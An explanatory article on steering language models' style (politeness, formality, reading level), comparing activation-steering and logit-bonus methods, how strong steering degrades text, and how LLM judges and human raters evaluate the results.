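Small differences in style are harder to detect. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) tested automatic measures of which of two texts better matched an author's style. When one model had written both texts for the same task, the accuracy of one measure fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Steering experiments also compare texts from one model, steered and unsteered, although added politeness is often easier to spot than a personal style.

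LLM judges also respond to things they should ignore:

- **Formatting.** *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of texts with identical content, one as plain prose and one with headings, lists and other markup. On a sample of 30 pairs, people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.
- **Style, when the question is about content.** *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that writing style influences LLM judges' scores for scientific ideas. A more formal rewrite might therefore get a higher score for content without deserving it.
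- **Labels.** The author of *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the file names of documents and found that this biased some models' ratings of the writing.

Researchers can deal with some of this by removing the formatting, hiding which text is the steered one and asking about each aspect separately.

Researchers can also show the judge two texts and ask which is more polite, instead of asking for a score. The judge then doesn't have to decide what "5 out of 7" means. A steering method's win rate is the share of pairs in which its text is judged more polite. Comparisons can also be easier for people. When Mir and colleagues asked raters which of two texts was more natural, agreement was 0.53, compared with at most 0.31 when raters scored texts one at a time. But comparing texts did not bring a similar gain in agreement about style.

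A win rate shows how often a text is judged more polite or formal than another, but not by how much. A method that adds one "please" to every answer could win 95% of its comparisons with unsteered text, and so could a method that makes every answer excessively deferential. The win rate also depends on which text is used for comparison. Judges may favour whichever text comes first, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders, although *Judging the Judges* found almost no such preference in the five models it tested.

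### Human ratings

All these measures are substitutes for human readers, who don't always agree either. Lai and colleagues had two people rate each of 640 rewritten sentences. Agreement was 0.86 for content and 0.66 for fluency, but only 0.52 for formality, the attribute researchers most want to measure.

More raters help. Lahiri collected two separate rounds of formality ratings, with five people rating each sentence in each round. The average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.68 over the whole collection but only 0.35 among news sentences, perhaps because news sentences differ less in formality. Tests of gentle steering have the same difficulty, because raters must tell apart texts that are nearly alike.

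### A human test of style vectors

Diallo and colleagues ran the most thorough human test of activation steering, which they describe as the first. They steered an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using style vectors derived from Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each of 19 prompts, the model wrote texts for six emotions at eight steering strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. After screening, 190 native English speakers took part, ten per prompt. Each rated 48 texts for comprehensibility and for the intensity of all six emotions, on scales from 0 to 7. They gave more than 7,000 ratings in total.

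The team also scored the emotions with a classifier. The table shows the average human rating for the intended emotion and how closely the classifier's scores followed the human ratings as the strength increased.

| Target emotion | Human rating, unsteered | Human rating at 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
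| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Steering worked for five emotions but failed for surprise. In the paper, the team's choice of target emotion had an effect size of 0.616 on ratings of disgust and 0.042 on ratings of surprise. Steering strength alone had a smaller effect on disgust, at 0.291, and about the same effect on surprise, at 0.043.

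The six correlations average 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement on text quality, but it was calculated from ratings of emotional intensity. Each correlation is based on just eight pairs of averages, one per strength, so it shows that the classifier follows the general trend, not that it rates individual texts correctly. The low correlation for surprise doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier was wrong, because the ratings hardly changed and so there was no trend to follow. People also hardly agreed about surprise, where the reliability of ten raters' average was 0.28, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions. The reliability of a single rater was below 0.45 for every emotion.

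When the team steered towards anger, human readers noticed more disgust as well, but they rated anger higher. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to over 0.5. Without the human ratings, the team might have concluded that steering towards anger mostly produces disgust.

For quality, Diallo and colleagues report that human and automatic scores for comprehensibility began to fall at about the same strength, without giving a correlation. The automatic scores came from the same model that had written the texts. The team recommends a strength of about 0.15, which keeps the text clear but delivers only part of the effect:

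| Steering towards disgust | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust, 0 to 7 | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Comprehensibility, 0 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |

At 0.15, the model's text had gained less than a third of the disgust it would show at full strength. The final step from 0.25 to 0.35 added very little disgust and made the text much harder to understand.

Nobody rated whether the content stayed the same, and the published examples suggest that it didn't. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about a comfortable household that watches television together. When steered towards anger, it described parents who can't afford a washing machine. When steered towards sadness, it described a father who worked long hours in a factory for little pay, and when steered towards joy, a family that spent the afternoon at the park.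 The readers may have been responding to sadder events as much as to a sadder style.

The study therefore provides good evidence that people notice steered emotion, but it didn't test politeness or formality. A classifier that detects disgust reliably may not do the same for politeness. "Send me your comments by Friday" is normal between close colleagues and abrupt in a letter to a stranger, and a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell whether it is normal or abrupt.

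## How do the steering methods work?

To make a model open a request with "Could you" rather than "Send", an experimenter has to find numbers in the model that vary with politeness and change them. Difference-of-means vectors, NeuroSteer, sNeuron-TST and Causal-Steer change activations, while SWAI changes the logits instead.

### Steering vectors from averages

A model's activations for a polite text differ from its activations for a rude one, and that difference can serve as a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses the simplest version, which takes two short prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other at a chosen layer. Any two prompts differ in many ways, so a vector from a single pair is noisy, and later methods average over many texts.

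Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, developed the kind of vector that Diallo and colleagues later tested on human readers. The method has four steps:

1. Run texts with style labels through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations of the texts in the target style, and separately those of all the other texts.
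3. Subtract the second average from the first: v = mean(target style) − mean(other styles).
4. While the model writes, multiply this vector by the steering strength λ and add it to the activations at the same layer: a′ = a + λv.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. The first tends to be higher in polite texts, and the second in texts about food.

| Text | First number | Second number |
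|---|---|---|
| Polite, about food | 3 | 2 |
| Polite, about traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Rude, about food | 1 | 2 |
| Rude, about traffic | −1 | 0 |

The polite texts average (2, 1) and the rude ones (0, 1), so the steering vector is (2, 0). Its food component is zero because both sets contain the same mix of topics.

Now the model is about to begin its second sentence about Mill Street, with an activation of (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, assume that no further layers follow. The logit of "Send" is twice the second number, that of "Could" is the sum of both numbers, and that of "Kindly" is 1.5 times the first. Without steering, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which gives the familiar 67%, 24% and 9%. Steering changes them as follows:

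| Strength λ | Activation | "Send" | "Could" | "Kindly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 4 | (8, 1) | 0% | 5% | 95% |

As the steering strength rises to about 1, the polite openings "Could" and "Kindly" both become more likely. Beyond that, "Could" becomes less likely, although it is also polite, because steering has a stronger effect on "Kindly". The same steering also applies to the next token, where "kindly" may again be the most likely word.

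When Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B, a chat model, towards sadness at a steering strength of 1, its description of a fictional character got stuck repeating "sadly". They found no strength that suited every style and prompt. Their examples use 0.8 for modern English and 1.6 for Shakespearean English, perhaps because the model already writes modern English and needs less steering.

A vector can also pick up content. In the toy example, if all the polite texts were about food and all the rude ones about traffic, the vector would be (4, 2) and would push towards food as well as politeness. Konen and colleagues built a vector for positive sentiment from Yelp restaurant reviews. When they asked the steered model about a typical family's day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners.

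Pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute reduce this problem. In contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters. One letter stands for an answer that shows the behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference over n pairs:

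v = (1/n) × Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer)]

With equal numbers of texts on both sides, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the arithmetic is the same as for style vectors. But the texts are chosen differently, with both texts in a pair containing the same question, so its topic cancels out in the subtraction.

Panickssery and colleagues read the activations at the answer letter and later add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Computing a vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Writing the pairs takes more work, which for politeness might mean writing hundreds of requests in both a polite and a rude version.

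### Sparse-autoencoder features

A steering vector made from averages includes every difference between the two sets of texts. Chen and colleagues' NeuroSteer instead builds its vector from smaller parts, the features of a sparse autoencoder.

First they need the autoencoder, which is trained to turn an activation into a much longer list of features and then reconstruct the activation from that list, with a penalty for using many features at once. For GPT-2 small, training took about 30 hours on one high-end consumer graphics card and used 300 million tokens of web text. About 28% of the resulting features were "dead", meaning they almost never became active. For Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from Google, the team downloaded a ready-made autoencoder. Each autoencoder can then be used for every attribute.

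Steering for politeness works like this:

1. Run polite and impolite texts through the model and the autoencoder. For each feature, calculate the share of tokens on which it is active, once for the polite texts and once for the impolite ones.
2. Subtract the impolite share from the polite share and keep the K features with the largest differences.
3. Set each of these features to its average activation and all the others to zero. Call this list Δz.
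4. Divide the list by its standard deviation σ, multiply it by the strength λ, decode it into an ordinary activation vector and add that to the residual stream.

In one formula, where Dec is the decoder and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

h′ = h + Dec(λ × Δz / (σ(Δz) + ε))

A feature that is active on 40% of polite tokens and 5% of impolite ones gets a score of 0.35. A feature that responds to commas might be active on 10% of the tokens in both sets, so it would score 0 and contribute nothing to the steering.

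The formula for Δz doesn't depend on the text the model is writing, so for a given strength NeuroSteer adds the same vector at every step, as Konen and colleagues do. The two methods differ only in how they compute that vector. NeuroSteer's selection removes features that both sets share, but it can't separate features for politeness from features for something that happens to go with it, such as a topic. Chen and colleagues warn that amplifying a feature can have unintended effects.

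The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In sentiment tests on GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers (numbered from 0), steering about 150 features in layers 6 to 8 gave the best compromise between effect and text quality. Steering in layers 0 to 2 produced repeated words such as "stupid", and steering in layers 9 to 11 had little effect.

### Switching off neurons

A method can make text more polite by removing rudeness instead of adding politeness. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) wanted to stop models from copying the original text when asked to change its style. When they asked LLaMA-3 to make polite sentences impolite, it returned 34% of them unchanged. Their method, sNeuron-TST, switches off neurons associated with the original text's style, which they hope will make the model choose words from the other style.

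A neuron here is a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately and holds about two thirds of a model's parameters. It counts as active when its value is above zero. To rewrite rude sentences politely, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Run rude and polite texts through the model and list the active neurons for each style.
2. Rank each list by activation value and keep the top k neurons. The team tried values of k from 500 to 10,000.
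3. Delete from the rude list every neuron that is also on the polite list.
4. Set the remaining "rude" neurons to zero while the model rewrites the sentence.
5. Adjust the token probabilities by comparing the last layer with an earlier one.

The third step removes neurons that appear in both lists, because the lists overlap heavily. When the team used a selection method from research on multilingual models, nearly 95% of the neurons it selected for Democratic and Republican texts were the same. Switching off shared neurons weakens the target style as well as the source style. Removing the overlap from the lists improved style accuracy in 11 of 12 transfer directions, all except Democratic to Republican.

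Switching neurons off makes the text less fluent. When the model rewrote rude sentences politely, switching off its "rude" neurons raised perplexity from 105 to 127, while the share of outputs that a classifier judged polite rose only from 79.5% to 80.1%. Switching off the "polite" neurons instead lowered that share to 65.5%. So these neurons affect politeness, but switching off the rude ones adds little when the model already succeeds in most cases.

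The fifth step is meant to repair the fluency. It adapts *DoLa* (2023), a technique for making models more factual. A program can convert the vector at any layer into next-token probabilities, as though the model ended there. DoLa then scores each token by how much its probability has grown between an earlier layer and the last one:

score = ln(p_last / p_earlier)

The method removes tokens with too little probability in the last layer, then uses softmax to turn the remaining scores back into probabilities. Suppose "Could" rises from 10% at the earlier layer to 40% at the last, while "Send" stays at 30%. The ratios of last-layer to earlier-layer probability are 4 and 1, so if only these two tokens remain, "Could" gets 80% and "Send" gets 20%. Lai and colleagues pick the earlier layer from the last few layers, where they found most of the style neurons, choosing the one whose probabilities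 differ most from the last layer's.

This favours words in the target style because their probability tends to jump late. Why it should improve fluency is less clear, since a polite word that doesn't fit the sentence could jump late too. Perplexity did fall back to 105 with the complete method, but the experiment that switches each step on and off separately reports only style accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this step caused the drop. Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluency.

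Users can't adjust the strength of the steering when they set neurons to zero, the way they can with a steering vector. The method also requires them to know the style of the source text, so it is better suited to rewriting than to answering questions.

### Comparing a model with an adapted copy

*Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) deals with leaking content by running the same text through the original model and a copy with a LoRA adapter, a small trained add-on that makes the copy write more formally. Because the text is the same in both runs, the difference in activations comes from the adapter.

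1. Train one adapter on formal texts and another on informal ones. An extra term in the training objective draws the activations of texts in the same style together and pushes those of different styles apart.
2. For each text, average the outputs of the feed-forward part of a layer over all the tokens of the answer, with and without the adapter, and subtract: Δv = f(adapted model, text) − f(original model, text).
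3. Reverse the sign of the informal differences, so that all of them point towards formality.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences vary most, and keep only the top eight.
5. Combine the differences into one vector v with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
6. Remove the adapters. During generation, scale the vector to length 1 and add it to the feed-forward outputs of several layers: z′ = z + λ × v/‖v‖.

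The geometric median limits the influence of unusual texts. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, so differences of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 13 give 2, while their mean is 4. The reasoning behind the fourth step is less convincing, because Wang and colleagues assume that style accounts for the largest variation among the differences, but a style signal of the same size in every text would cause no variation.

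Their main test was on conceptual complexity, or how much knowledge an explanation requires. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it answered 100 questions from a collection of requests for simple explanations, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Difficulty, steered up | Difficulty, steered down | Scientific accuracy, up | Scientific accuracy, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition, last token | 5.37 | 4.18 | 8.19 | 7.58 |
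| The same, averaged over all tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 7.91 | 6.59 |
| Blending the weights of two adapters | 8.36 | 3.47 | 7.60 | 7.64 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 8.59 | 6.85 |
| Causal-Steer, trained on simple texts only | 8.40 | 2.80 | 8.56 | 6.76 |

Causal-Steer has the widest range, but most of its advantage over ordinary contrastive activation addition comes from a much simpler change, averaging over all tokens instead of reading only the last one. That change alone raised the older method from 5.37 to 8.00. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, going back to the last token cut the upward score from 8.42 to 4.26, while removing the comparison with the adapter, the paper's central idea, cut it only to 7.90. This makes sense because style is spread over a whole text, and a single token may hardly reflect it.

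The last row of the table is the best evidence that the method can work without opposing texts. Wang and colleagues trained a single adapter on simple answers, reversed the resulting vector, and got complex answers almost as difficult as those from the full method.

Quality dropped more on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering towards simple answers reduced difficulty to 1.92, but scientific accuracy was only 4.06 and fluency 6.58. Blending the adapters' weights reduced difficulty less, to 2.96, but kept accuracy at 7.26 and fluency at 9.29.

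GPT-4.1 rated formality on a scale where ordinary model output scores 5. When steering Qwen to be more formal, Causal-Steer scored 8.61, blended adapters 7.58, and contrastive activation addition with averaging 6.83. When steering it to be less formal, the scores were 2.22, 2.40 and 2.30, in the same order. Blended adapters produced more fluent formal text than Causal-Steer, scoring 9.37 against 8.66 for fluency.

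In a detoxification test on Llama 2, the maximum toxicity score from the Perspective API fell from 0.18 to 0.06 on highly toxic prompts and from 0.10 to 0.05 on random ones. The best competing method reached 0.09 on the highly toxic prompts and 0.06 on the random ones.

Human readers compared only the complexity results. Three annotators saw answers to 50 questions from three methods, without knowing which method produced each answer, and chose the best and worst of each set. They picked Causal-Steer as best 65% of the time for complex answers and 59% for simple ones. Contrastive activation addition with averaging came second, with 23% and 26%.

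Wang and colleagues present the method as one that needs no paired texts, and the calculation doesn't use any pairing. But their formality data came from 16,000 pairs of formal and informal sentences, and their toxicity data also began as pairs. GPT-4.1 turned each pair into a question with two answers. The formal and informal sets therefore covered the same topics, which keeps differences in content out of the vector. The formality results don't show how well the method would work when the topics differ, as with formal legal texts and informal sports chat.

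### Adding a bonus to likely words

SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, counts how often each token occurs in polite texts and in other texts, then gives the typically polite tokens a bonus while the model writes. It needs no activations.

The counting happens once, in advance. If a token occurs c₁ times among N₁ tokens of polite text and c₂ times among N₂ tokens of other text, then, leaving out a small correction for rare tokens, its log-odds score is

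s = ln[c₁ / (N₁ − c₁)] − ln[c₂ / (N₂ − c₂)]

A positive score means that the token is more typical of polite text. Rare tokens can get a high score by chance, so An and colleagues divide by an estimate of the uncertainty:

z = s / √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)

Here are two invented tokens, each three times as common in 10,000 tokens of polite text as in 10,000 tokens of other text:

| Token | Polite count | Other count | s | z |
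|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common token | 120 | 40 | 1.11 | 6.1 |
| Rare token | 3 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

The log-odds are nearly the same, but only the common token has solid evidence behind it. In the team's politeness table, built from online requests, "Thanks" scores 11.9, " please" 8.7 and " Could" 5.8. The token most typical of impolite requests is " why".

At each step of writing, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest z. The limit to 100 tokens is the method's main protection for fluency, because a polite word that makes no sense at that point is unlikely to be among them and so gets no bonus.

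A token's score determines whether it gets the bonus but doesn't affect the size of the bonus. The top half of the tokens get the bonus even if their scores are low. In the politeness experiments, about two thirds of the favoured tokens had positive scores, and most of the rest were not in the table. The steering still depends on the scores in the table. When An and colleagues shuffled them among the tokens, accuracy on politeness fell by 25 to 36 percentage points.

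SWAI's table gives each token one score, regardless of context. " please" gets the same score in "could you please help" and "will you please stop", and SWAI can't recognise a polite sentence made of ordinary words.

### What each method requires

| Method | Text | Extra training | What changes during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style vectors | Labelled by style | None | Activations at chosen layers |
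| Contrastive activation addition | Matched pairs | None | Residual stream at one layer |
| NeuroSteer | Labelled by style | A sparse autoencoder, reusable for other attributes | Residual stream at one layer |
| sNeuron-TST | Labelled, in both styles | None | Individual neurons, then token probabilities |
| Causal-Steer | Labelled; one style can be enough | One or two small adapters per attribute | Feed-forward outputs at six layers |
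| SWAI | Labelled by style | None | Logits of likely tokens |

### Why strong pushes damage the text

As steering gets stronger, each further increase adds less of the target style and does more damage. Chen and colleagues found this in sentiment tests on GPT-2 small, in which they gave the model negative openings and steered it towards positive continuations.

| NeuroSteer strength | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
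|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 29.3 |
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 125.8 |

Beyond 0.6 there was almost no sentiment left to gain, but perplexity nearly quadrupled.

Steering too strongly can also weaken the style itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and styles. The intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling towards zero. With SWAI, accuracy on reading level similarly rose from 65% with a bonus of 1 to 85% with 1.5, then dropped with 2 and 2.5, because incoherent text no longer reads as elementary or advanced.

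One explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), which analyses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. The paper proves that as the push grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target style peak earlier than those within it, so there is a range of strengths at which the style is strong and many suitable words are still available. At very high strengths, almost all the probability goes to the few tokens most strongly associated with the target, as happened with "Could" and "Kindly" in the toy example.

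The proof assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, which isn't true of real language, but the team found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models. The position of the peak also depends on the text so far, so a fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, as Konen and colleagues observed.

Another explanation is that steering gives the later layers activations unlike those they received in training, which came only from ordinary text. In the toy example, the four texts have first numbers between −1 and 3, but a strength of 4 moves the activation to 8. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes normal activations as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, in activation space. The further a push moves an activation off this surface, the less reliably the remaining layers can decode it. The paper assumes this and does not prove it.

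Some evidence supports this. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a model trained on normal activations to correct steered ones, and the correction helps most when the steering is strong. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), stronger uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion moved the activations further, and coherence fell. Two alternative methods moved the activations much less.

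Both explanations can be true. The first would apply even if every layer worked perfectly, because a large enough push always leaves a few tokens with most of the probability. The second adds errors in the layers after the push. Repetition then compounds the problem, because the model predicts each new word from text that includes the repeated ones.

### Steering three attention heads

If a push does damage because it changes too many things at once, a narrower push should do less damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They suspected that the problem lies in the residual stream, which collects the results of all earlier layers. A difference of averages taken there contains facts, topics and other information unrelated to style, and a strong push amplifies all of it.

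They looked for the place where the style enters the stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and this part consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head adds its own vector to the stream. The search has two stages:

1. Calculate difference-of-means vectors at every layer and compare their directions. In both models the direction turned sharply at one attention layer and then stayed almost constant. This was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama.
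2. Within that layer, score each head by the dot product of its own contribution and the vector for the whole attention part.

Suppose the vector for the whole attention part is (4, 0), and three heads contribute (4, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). Their scores, the dot products with the whole vector, are 16, 4 and −4. The first head supplies most of the style, and the last reduces it.

In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. Izawa and colleagues call these three heads Style Modulation Heads. As a check, they prompted Qwen to adopt a trait and set high-scoring heads to zero, starting with those three. The trait faded, while coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same.

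For the main comparison, the team steered at five places in the model, both to bring out and to suppress each trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored trait and coherence from 0 to 100. The team compared methods by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more, which is fairer than comparing them at a single strength. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For humour in Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual residual-stream intervention.

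All three exceptions in Llama came from steering toward evil, sycophancy or hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, while steering the three heads scored only 38.5. The team suggests that harmful behaviour isn't purely stylistic and also depends on other parts of the model.

The experiments also cast doubt on a common safety check, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, because a model can still pick the right answers when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Panickssery and colleagues reported that their vectors hardly affected MMLU scores. Izawa and colleagues found that scores for Qwen and Llama fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent.

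The result may not carry over neatly to larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the team found similar heads, but they were spread over several layers, so there was no single small group to steer. The team didn't test formality or politeness. Of the six traits tested, humour and passion are the closest to style attributes, and steering the three heads worked best for bringing out either one.

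## How well can formality, politeness and reading level be steered?

Language models usually succeed at making a casual message formal, but in some tests they fail most of the time at making a formal message casual. Politeness shows the same pattern. The gap is largest when researchers prompt the model for a rewrite and count how many outputs a classifier accepts. It shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when they change the model's activations instead. Reading level is easier to lower than to raise.

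Most of the models tested here are small or a few years old, from GPT-2 small to versions of Llama 3, so the percentages are better evidence of how the methods compare than of what the best current models can do.

### Formality

Lai and colleagues, who developed sNeuron-TST, found a very large gap. They had Llama 3 rewrite sentences in the opposite style, with and without switching off neurons, and used a classifier to decide whether each result had the requested style. They tested formality on 500 sentences from GYAFC and politeness on 2,000 sentences from another dataset.

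| Direction | 8B, instruction only | 8B, sNeuron-TST | 70B, instruction only | 70B, sNeuron-TST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0% | 80.8% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.6% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 23.3% | 15.1% | 24.9% |

The paper's tables label each column with the style of the source text, so readers can easily mistake the direction of a rewrite. Switching off neurons helped most in the hard directions, but most rewrites in those directions still failed. Model size made little difference.

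Making text formal and making it informal aren't equally difficult, though. In one example, Llama 3 changes "my exams r not over yet" in the source text to "my exams are not over yet", and much of the task is correcting the spelling. To make a correct sentence informal, a model has to add something, such as slang or contractions, and the instruction doesn't specify what.

GYAFC may also set a low bar for formality. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on different formality datasets and tested how well it turned informal text into formal text. Training on GYAFC gave an F1 of 0.06, while training on a smaller dataset with three levels of formality gave 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a classifier misses correct results or returns false ones. The paper concludes that GYAFC has too little truly formal writing to learn from. If so, Llama 3's 80% success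 rate may mostly reflect its ability to tidy up sentences.

The gap largely disappears in the Causal-Steer experiments, which measured how much steering changed the formality of a model's answers. Causal-Steer raised formality somewhat more than it lowered it, blended adapters raised and lowered it about equally, and contrastive activation addition lowered it more than it raised it.

People may barely notice a change that looks large on an automatic measure. *Nearest Neighbor Language Models for Stylistic Controllable Generation* (Trotta, Flek and Welch, 2022) used a model that looks up similar passages in stored text and borrows their next words. Each passage had a style value, so the model could look for formal or polite ones. Adding these values lowered perplexity after training from 77 to 60 on formality data and from 126 to 78 on politeness data, although the extra parameters may account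 for part of the gain.

Eleven students then compared pairs of continuations. Across formality, politeness and toxicity, they preferred the new model's style 52.7% of the time and the ordinary model's 47.3%. With 440 questions and only two to four raters per pair, such a small difference could easily be chance.

### Politeness

In Lai and colleagues' test, Llama 3 often failed to make polite sentences impolite, only partly because it copied them. Copies made up 34% of its outputs. If the classifier counted all of these as polite, about half of the outputs had changed but were still not rude enough.

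Even steering in the easy direction can change the meaning of a sentence. Given "It's hot, open the window", the unsteered model added "please". With sNeuron-TST, it wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but changes who opens the window.

#### NeuroSteer on GPT-2

Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they steered the activations of GPT-2 small, a model not trained to follow instructions. Each of their four tests used openings that leaned one way and counted how many continuations leaned the other way. The sentiment test used 2,500 prompts and a sentiment classifier, and the toxicity test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts and the Perspective API.

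For politeness, Chen and colleagues used three quarters of about 10,900 labelled texts for training and the rest for testing. They steered GPT-2 at layer 6 and used Qwen as the judge. The table also shows their two baselines, both trained versions of GPT-2.

| Method | Impolite continuations of polite prompts | Polite continuations of impolite prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 4.8% | 5.0% | – |
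| Training all weights | 8.1% | 19.4% | 15.9 |
| LoRA | 6.6% | 18.3% | 8.3 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.1 | 23.4% | 10.3% | 15.4 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.3 | 52.4% | 26.6% | 34.8 |

At a strength of 0.3, NeuroSteer had the highest score in both directions, but its perplexity was more than four times that of LoRA. It is more informative to compare NeuroSteer at 0.1 with full training, because both had a perplexity of about 15 to 16. NeuroSteer was almost three times as successful at making text impolite, while full training was almost twice as successful at making it polite. So the easier direction depended on the method, even though the model and data were the same.

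Chen and colleagues report one perplexity figure per setting, so it isn't clear which direction degraded the text more. LoRA's low perplexity may partly reflect repetition, since its three-word sequences were less varied than NeuroSteer's (0.83 against 0.93 at a strength of 0.3, where 1 means no repeats).

Politeness was also harder to change than sentiment. At a strength of 0.3, nearly half of the polite prompts and nearly three quarters of the impolite ones didn't lead to a switch. In the sentiment test, a strength of 0.6 turned 98% of negative openings into positive continuations. Chen and colleagues report no politeness results above 0.3, so the lower strength may explain part of the difference.

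#### Adding bonuses to polite words

An and colleagues tested SWAI, which gives a bonus to tokens typical of the target style, on two untuned Llama models. For politeness, the models rewrote online requests as polite, neutral or impolite, and GPT-4o labelled the results. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) adapted the method to diffusion language models, which start with a block of blank positions and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. DLM-SWAI adjusts every blank position at each step by an amount that depends on the token's score.

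An and Han used two instruction-tuned models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, and had GPT-5-mini judge the output. Politeness and reading level each had three levels, and the table shows how often the output matched the requested one. Random guessing would give 33% if the three levels were equally common.

| Model | Politeness, prompt | Politeness, word bonus | Reading level, prompt | Reading level, word bonus |
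|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 56.7% | 77.2% | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 49.5% | 79.2% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| LLaDA 8B, tuned | 63.2% | 64.0% | 34.9% | 56.5% |
| Dream 7B, tuned | 52.6% | 60.5% | 30.5% | 65.5% |

The smaller Llama did slightly better than the larger one on politeness but much worse on reading level. An and colleagues suggest that politeness needs less capacity because a model doesn't have to keep it up over a long text. These outputs had at most 50 tokens, so a single "thanks" could make a large difference.

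SWAI's strongest competitor on politeness was DExperts, an older method that adjusts the logits by comparing two specially trained models. DExperts reached 68.8% on the larger Llama and 71.4% on the smaller one. Its perplexity was lower than SWAI's on both (15.6 against 25.9, and 21.7 against 31.9), but SWAI has the advantage of needing no extra trained models.

The politeness scores may be too high, because GPT-4o's instructions list greetings, thanks and "please" among the signs of politeness, and SWAI gives bonuses to the same kinds of words. An and colleagues checked the reading-level results with human readers, but not the politeness results.

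In the diffusion experiments, accuracy kept rising with steering strength even at settings where the text broke down, so a high score did not guarantee real politeness. At a strength of 2, one supposedly polite request consisted mostly of "for you" repeated over and over. An and Han therefore chose much lower strengths, 0.7 for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream.

At ordinary settings, the differences between polite and impolite outputs can be hard to see. One source text is a question about where someone learned English and how they came to take on a third language. The impolite version reads "Why are you considering learning an additional language?", which few readers would find rude. The polite version reads "how have you added a third language?", which is odd rather than polite.

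Both diffusion models produced "polite" text more reliably than "neutral" or "impolite" text. Llama 3 showed the same bias toward politeness in the rewriting test, although the method was different.

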